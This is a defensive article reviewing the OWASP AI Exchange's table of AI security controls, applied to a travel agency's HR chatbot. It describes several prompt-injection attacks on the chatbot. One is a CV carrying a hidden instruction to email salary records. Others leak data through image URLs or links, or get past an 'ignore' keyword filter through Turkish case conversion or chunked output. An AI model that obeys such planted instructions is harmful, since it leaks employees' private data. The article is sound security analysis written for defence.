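A company can make extra accounts harder to get, for instance by verifying identities, and it can cap total use across all accounts. Neither measure is sufficient. A total cap low enough to stop the attacker may also block customers on a busy day, and 100 accounts that each stay within their limit look normal one at a time. The company therefore also has to compare queries across accounts to find groups that together cover the model's possible inputs unusually systematically. It has to monitor single accounts too, because an attacker with one account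 will still have a copy of the model after 100 days if nobody detects the copying.

Attacks vary greatly in how many queries they need. According to the Exchange, evasion and model inversion typically take thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model, and roughly a tenth of that with full knowledge. Adversarial patches, which are small visible changes such as a sticker on a traffic sign, take tens of queries. An evasion attack prepared on a similar model needs no trial queries on the target, and a prompt injection may work on the first attempt, so rate limits have little effect on either.

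A useful monitoring log records the input, the output, the user and the model version, because the same input can produce a different answer after an update or even on a second attempt. Logs can also leak, so for systems that retrieve documents, the Exchange recommends recording document identifiers and hashes instead of the text. Monitoring reduces harm only if a person or an automated system responds in time. An agent can keep acting while staff investigate, so they may have to switch it off or revoke its credentials first.

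OWASP's April 2026 table lists these three controls in six of its seven rows on model use. The exception is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user. Restricting the user's access or number of queries would not stop that attacker.

Monitoring, however, can still reveal what an assistant did after reading a hidden instruction. The OWASP AI Exchange lists all three controls in its detailed entry on indirect prompt injection, and advises operators to watch for sensitive actions that follow the retrieval of outside content. The retrieval logs it describes are meant to let investigators trace a hidden instruction back to the document that contained it. The missing entry for MONITOR USE therefore looks like a mistake in the table. The case for including the other two controls is weaker, but an attacker may also have an account on which to test hidden instructions,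 and a cap on an agent's tool calls limits how much a hijacked agent can do before someone stops it.

### Checking inputs and outputs

The next group of controls examines or changes what goes into a model and what comes out. Each has a known way around it.

| Control | What it does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ANOMALOUS INPUT HANDLING | Flags input unlike the training data | Evasion inputs made to resemble normal ones |
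| EVASION INPUT HANDLING | Looks for signs of deliberate manipulation in a single input | Inputs designed to fool the detector as well as the model |
| UNWANTED INPUT SERIES HANDLING | Looks for many similar or unusually systematic queries | Queries spread over several accounts |
| OBSCURE CONFIDENCE | Rounds or hides the model's confidence scores | Repeated small changes to the input that reveal where the answer flips |
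| SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING | Blocks or masks personal data, passwords and other secrets | Secrets that the model has encoded or paraphrased |

The first three serve the row on evasion, and the last three serve rows on leaked training data or copied models.

Ordinary programming errors can defeat these filters too. Many chatbots send an answer to the user piece by piece. If a password is split across two pieces and the filter checks each separately, neither piece matches, and the first half has already gone out when the second arrives. The Exchange cites a report that found this defect in four systems. Its remedy is to hold text back until the filter can tell that it doesn't end partway through a secret.

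False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. A service might receive 100,000 legitimate requests and ten attacks a day. A detector that catches nine of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate requests would raise 1,009 alarms, fewer than 1% of them real. Blocking every flagged request would inconvenience up to a thousand customers a day, and staff who review them all may stop paying attention.

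Other controls directly reduce the quality of the model's output. INPUT DISTORTION adds noise to an image or compresses it, which can destroy a carefully calculated manipulation but also removes detail the model needs. A partial solution is to run the model on both the original and a distorted copy, and use the answer for the original unless the two answers differ sharply. TRAIN ADVERSARIAL teaches the model the right answers to manipulated examples. It makes training much more expensive, and the result may not hold up against new attack methods. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that many controls can make a model less correct, and that changes to its training can have unintended side effects. A team that adds every control in the evasion row could end up with a slower, less accurate model that a determined attacker can still fool.

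### How well defences against prompt injection hold up

PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING, which applies to both rows on prompt injection, begins by removing invisible characters and converting look-alike letters from other alphabets, so that a filter can recognise suspicious words. This is easy to get wrong. For example, on a computer set to Turkish, converting "IGNORE" to lower case can produce "ıgnore", with a dotless "ı", which a filter searching for "ignore" will miss.

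Cleaning does not help when the attacker phrases the instruction differently. For high-risk systems, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends using a second language model to judge whether a text contains a malicious instruction. The second model can recognise meaning as well as wording, but it is slower and more expensive, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. Detection may also be worse in some languages, so the Exchange advises measuring how many attacks a detector misses in each supported language.

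INPUT SEGREGATION addresses only indirect prompt injection. The application puts markers around outside content, such as an email or a web page, and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in that content, but most current models have no strict mechanism for ignoring them.

The Exchange arranges its defences against prompt injection in seven layers. The first two, model alignment and the handling of input and output, are meant to stop the attack from working. The other five limit the damage through oversight and least privilege. The Exchange concludes that after the first two layers "it should be assumed that prompt injection can still happen". It supports this with the known flaws of each layer but gives no success rates, so a team can't use it to estimate how many attacks will get through. For that, the Exchange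 recommends testing the team's own system with tailored attacks and finding out what harm the successful ones could do.

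## Choosing controls for one system, and where the table falls short

The periodic table lists more controls than any one system needs, so the OWASP AI Exchange recommends a ten-step risk analysis to narrow them down. A team first works through a decision tree to find the threats that could apply to its system. It then estimates how likely and how harmful each one is, and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. For the risks it wants to reduce, the team decides which ones a supplier should handle, checks that the supplier does so, and looks up controls for the rest in the table. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk, and the team repeats the analysis when the system or the attacks change.

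The Exchange mentions a small travel agency with an HR chatbot among the intended users of this procedure. Suppose the chatbot uses a large language model that a supplier trained and hosts. Staff type questions into a chat window in their browser. The chatbot searches a store of HR documents, including pay records, leave policies and job applicants' CVs, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It can also send email.

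### Which threats apply

The agency would answer the questions in the decision tree roughly as follows:

| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | Yes | Consider direct prompt injection by staff and indirect prompt injection through CVs |
| Who trains the model? | The supplier | Consider supply-chain model poisoning |
| Does the system add data to the input? | Yes, HR documents and a system prompt | Consider manipulation and leaks of augmentation data |
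| Who runs the model? | The supplier | The supplier has to prevent runtime model poisoning |
| Does the model perform a classification task? | No | Evasion falls away |
| Can the model trigger actions? | Yes, it can send email | Manipulation can do more harm |
| Could an action send sensitive data to an attacker? | Yes | An attacker could steal HR data |
| Does the agency train a model on sensitive data? | No | Attacks on training data fall away, but HR documents can still appear in answers |
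| Does the agency have its own model to steal? | No | Model theft falls away |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes | Consider input data leaks |
| Does the model produce text? | Yes | Consider output that contains conventional injection |

AI resource exhaustion, in which heavy use makes a system unavailable or expensive, always applies. So do the ordinary threats to any software.

These answers rule out eight of the table's eighteen rows: evasion, two kinds of development-time poisoning, two rows on training data and all three on model theft. Somebody could still poison the supplier's training data, but for the agency this is part of a single threat, a poisoned model from the supplier. Ruling out threats saves work. According to an unsigned passage in the guide, there are "many cases of protections in place for threats that effectively don't matter".

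Evasion would become a threat again if the agency used the assistant to sort applicants into suitable and unsuitable, because that is a classification task. An applicant could then fill a CV with words that make a "suitable" result more likely, without giving the model any instructions. The agency has no model of its own for attackers to steal, but they can probably buy access to the supplier's model and practise on it.

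The table lists disclosure in output under training data, so the agency, which has no training data, could easily rule out the threat by mistake. Under the decision tree, teams avoid this mistake by treating augmentation data as if it were training data. This matters for the HR assistant because document stores used for RAG rarely enforce the access rights of the documents' source systems. An employee who asks about a colleague's sick leave might get an answer from a file they aren't allowed to open, even without an attack.

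### Which threats matter

A threat on the list may still not be worth treating. OWASP suggests estimating a threat's likelihood from attackers' access, motives, skills and number, and their risk of getting caught. Its example is a model that diagnoses skin disease from photographs. Patients normally have no reason to fool it, but someone seeking compensation for a disease supposedly caused by restaurant food might.

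At the travel agency, indirect prompt injection is a serious risk because anyone can send in a CV, and applicants have an obvious motive to influence the assistant. Direct prompt injection does little harm if an employee tricks the assistant into being rude, but a lot if the assistant reveals pay records. Limiting each search to documents the employee may open is a better defence against such leaks than filtering questions.

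The agency can reduce a risk with controls, or avoid it, for instance by keeping pay records out of the document store. It can transfer some of the financial risk to an insurer, although that wouldn't make leaked salaries private again. (The Exchange also lists federated learning and transfer learning as ways to transfer risk. This looks like a mistake, since both are training methods and neither makes someone else bear the loss.)

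### Dividing the work with the supplier

The table below shows one reasonable way to divide the work for the remaining threats. Its second column uses the same short labels for bundles of controls as the full table.

| Threat | Controls in the April 2026 table | Agency's part | Supplier's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Limit behaviour; guard use; MODEL ALIGNMENT, PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING | Restrict permissions, require a login, monitor use | Train the model to resist manipulation |
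| Indirect prompt injection | Limit behaviour; INPUT SEGREGATION, PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING | Mark and screen CVs, restrict email | Train the model to ignore instructions in marked text |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | Limit behaviour; guard development; SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE, MODEL ENSEMBLE | Choose a supplier and ask for evidence | Protect the training data and model |
| Direct runtime model poisoning | Limit behaviour; RUNTIME MODEL INTEGRITY, RUNTIME MODEL IO INTEGRITY | Ask for evidence | Protect the running model |
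| Disclosure in output | Limit data; guard use; SENSITIVE OUTPUT HANDLING | Store fewer documents, enforce each user's access rights | Keep secrets out of the training data |
| Input data leak | MODEL INPUT CONFIDENTIALITY | Send less data, choose strict retention settings | Encrypt data, limit logging |
| Output contains conventional injection | ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT | Encode answers, restrict links and images | None |
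| AI resource exhaustion | Guard use; DOS INPUT VALIDATION, LIMIT RESOURCES | Cap use and spending | Provide capacity, limit rates |
| Augmentation data manipulation | No row | Restrict and record changes to documents | None, unless it hosts the store |
| Direct augmentation data leak | No row | Protect the store, its index and backups | None, unless it hosts the store |

The agency should agree this division with the supplier in writing. The Exchange recommends recording responsibilities for each component, because one product may combine several models. For example, the assistant's search function might use another company's model to convert documents into embeddings, and that company would then receive the pay records too.

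Much of the supplier's part is hard to check because, as OWASP acknowledges, model providers are typically not very open about their security. If a provider won't explain how it handles a risk, the agency can accept the risk, add its own protections or choose another provider.

The Exchange advises customers to ask a provider about logs, retention and where the model runs, since a "private instance" may refer only to the interface, not the model. They should also ask whether the provider trains on their input. The Exchange plays down this concern, arguing that secret training would be discovered because "there are ways to tell". It doesn't say what these are, so the agency would do better to get a commitment in the contract.

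The agency could instead run an open model on its own servers. The Exchange considers this the safest option for data that must not leave the company, but warns that the model will typically be less capable. A large provider may also protect its servers better than a small travel agency can. If the approved assistant is too weak to be useful, staff may paste HR documents into a free chatbot, which would send the data outside the company anyway.

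### The lethal trifecta

The most serious risk to the HR assistant comes from a combination that the Exchange, following Simon Willison, calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use a language model to steal data if three conditions hold:

1. The attacker can get text into the model's input while it is working for someone with access to the data.
2. The model, or an agent connected to it, can read the data.
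3. The model or agent can send the data to the attacker.

The HR assistant meets all three. An applicant could submit a CV with a hidden instruction in white text to look up everyone's salary and email the list to an outside address. When an HR officer asks for a summary of the applicants, the assistant retrieves the CV and reads the instruction. The assistant can find the pay records because the officer is allowed to see them, and it sends them out using its email function.

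Removing any one condition stops this theft. The agency could use a separate assistant, with no access to pay records, to read CVs, or it could prevent the assistant from emailing anyone outside the company. Either is more reliable than trying to recognise every malicious CV.

### Removing email

Suppose the agency goes further and removes the email function. The Exchange gives a similar case as an example of a threat that needs no treatment. OWASP says indirect prompt injection "remains theoretical" if a company is concerned only about leaks and its system cannot send data to an attacker.

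That follows if both conditions hold, but removing email is not enough to meet the second. The hidden text in the CV could make the model put the salaries in the web address of an image, as in the attack under ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT. If the chat window blocked images, a link labelled "portfolio" could carry the same data, and someone reading about an applicant might well click it. The Exchange warns about both methods in the same decision tree. According to its section on RAG, access to sensitive documents and a visible link are enough for the trifecta, even if the system can't take actions.

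To close these routes, the agency would have to display answers as plain text or allow links and images only from approved addresses. It would also have to prevent the assistant from opening web pages, since a request for a page can carry data too. These measures are also controls, and somebody has to maintain them. A developer who later adds image previews to the chat window may not know that the agency left prompt injection untreated because the window had no such previews.

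The agency has concerns besides leaks. As in van der Veer's example, a hidden line in a CV can make the assistant recommend an unsuitable applicant. The Exchange's claim would better suit a plain-text search tool whose users always check the original document before acting.

The rest of the decision tree partly protects against this mistake. Because the assistant produces text, the agency still has to consider injection in the output, whatever it decides about prompt injection. But output encoding that only neutralises scripts would leave ordinary links working.

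### Threats without a row

In late October 2026, OWASP's AI security matrix still had no rows for augmentation data. This gap matters here because the document store is probably the agency's most valuable AI asset. Yet according to the RAG section of the same edition, the table already lists the controls for all the threats that section describes. A team that relied on that statement would miss AUGMENTATION DATA INTEGRITY and AUGMENTATION DATA CONFIDENTIALITY, the two controls written to protect augmentation data.

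The row on indirect prompt injection doesn't fill the gap, because an attacker can change an answer without giving the model any instructions. For example, an employee who can edit the leave policy could change 25 days to 40, and a filter that looks for hidden commands wouldn't detect it. Attackers with access to the search index can also change which passages the assistant retrieves without editing the documents.

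Controls that fail are another weak point. If the check on a user's access rights stops working and the assistant answers anyway, an attacker can get past the check by making it fail. The Exchange recommends refusing the request instead. When the agency deletes a rejected applicant's CV, fragments may also remain in the search index or in saved answers, and the assistant may keep using them.

The gap partly results from an improvement elsewhere in the guide. In the guide's 2025 edition, OWASP told teams with RAG systems to protect their documents against data poisoning, which has a row in the table. Several controls in that row concern model training and do nothing for a document store. It therefore made sense to treat augmentation data separately, but OWASP did not add rows for it. The SANS Institute's *Critical AI Security Guidelines* has a separate part on protecting augmentation data.

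The table has no rows for two other threats. OWASP's *Input threats* includes forging or altering messages between agents, and in its April 2026 decision tree, OWASP tells companies with their own models to consider leaks of source code and configuration. These omissions don't affect the HR assistant, which has only one agent and no model of its own. But because of them, a team should start with the decision tree and use the table only to look up controls for the threats it finds.

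### What risk analysis can't supply

The table also doesn't show how likely an attack is, what a control costs, how well it works or which control to apply first. According to the Exchange, these depend on the system. OWASP advises teams to weigh each control's cost against its effectiveness and the level of risk, and to start with the highest risks and the cheapest improvements.

This is a good answer for likelihood and cost, because a general table can't account for who wants the agency's pay records or what its developers charge. The agency can also set some priorities without precise figures. For example, restricting email to company addresses is cheap and completely blocks one route to outsiders, so it should come early.

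The table is less useful for judging how effective a control is. Suppose that, after restricting email, the agency still estimates a 5% chance per year of a leak that would cost €200,000, an expected loss of €10,000 a year. If a second language model that screens CVs for hidden instructions costs €4,000 a year, it is worth buying only if it reduces the chance of a leak by more than 40%. The agency can't determine this from the table or the risk analysis. It would have to test the screening model, and a small travel agency may not have the skills to do so.

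Published success rates would be imperfect because results vary between systems and attackers adapt. But the table could at least distinguish controls that block an action outright from those that only make an attack less likely. The Exchange already makes this distinction elsewhere, for example when it classes MODEL ALIGNMENT as probabilistic.

The test for when to stop has a related weakness. According to the Exchange, a system is secure enough when the organisation can transfer, avoid or accept every risk it has identified. A careless company could meet this standard by accepting large risks or failing to identify them.

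### Comparison with other frameworks

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from a separate OWASP project, does rank risks. In the announcement of the 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said it was the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. The top three risks, in order, are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model too much freedom to act. These correspond closely to the three parts of the lethal trifecta, so the travel agency would quickly find its worst problem in the list.

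A general ranking can mislead in a particular case, though. Improper handling of output is tenth on the list, but once the agency has removed email, it is the most likely way for data to leak. The list also omits leaks of the input sent to a supplier, which matter greatly when that input includes pay records. The Exchange describes the list as a quick way to raise awareness and its own guide as more complete.

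*AI Defense Matrix*, by Zeltser and Yu, is more useful for planning what to do after an attack. It lists eight kinds of AI asset and gives each a cell for governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. These are the six functions of a widely used cybersecurity framework from the US standards body NIST. One row covers prompts, retrieved documents and agents' memory. If the agency found a malicious CV, that row would suggest ending the session, isolating the source, restoring the database and rebuilding the index.

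The periodic table has no columns for response or recovery, although the Exchange covers incident response in its governance controls. The AI Defense Matrix, however, doesn't trace each attack from entry point to impact, and many of its cells contain only a few words. It doesn't measure effectiveness either. The agency could use the periodic table to choose protections and the AI Defense Matrix to check that it has a plan for when they fail.

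### Adoption and influence

The Exchange says its summary of essential threats and controls is completely aligned with the SANS guidelines. Zeltser and Yu also describe version 1.4 of those guidelines as aligned with the Exchange. This is some outside confirmation, although SANS and the Exchange work together.

The Exchange's influence on formal standards may matter more. OWASP says the project contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and another 70 to prEN 18282, the draft European standard for the AI Act. A substantial contribution is plausible because Van der Veer is a co-editor of prEN 18282, but the page counts don't show how much of the text the standards bodies kept.

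In November 2026, OWASP still called the AI Act standard a draft. Work on it had continued into that summer, when at least one member of the OWASP project was reviewing it, according to OWASP's list of contributors. OWASP called ISO/IEC 27090 "the global AI security standard" but did not say whether ISO had published a final version.

Security practitioners also recommend the guide. *OWASP AI Exchange*, an article by the security software company Snyk, advises teams to start with the decision tree and then use the matrix or table. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber has explained the guide's threats and controls. The Exchange itself publishes endorsements from staff at Lenovo, Peloton and Dutch Railways.

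Adoption and praise are not evidence that the table makes systems safer. To test this directly, researchers could give several teams the same system to protect, let only half of them use the table, and have independent attackers try to break into each team's version. A smaller study that counted the relevant threats each team found and the unnecessary controls it added could also be informative.
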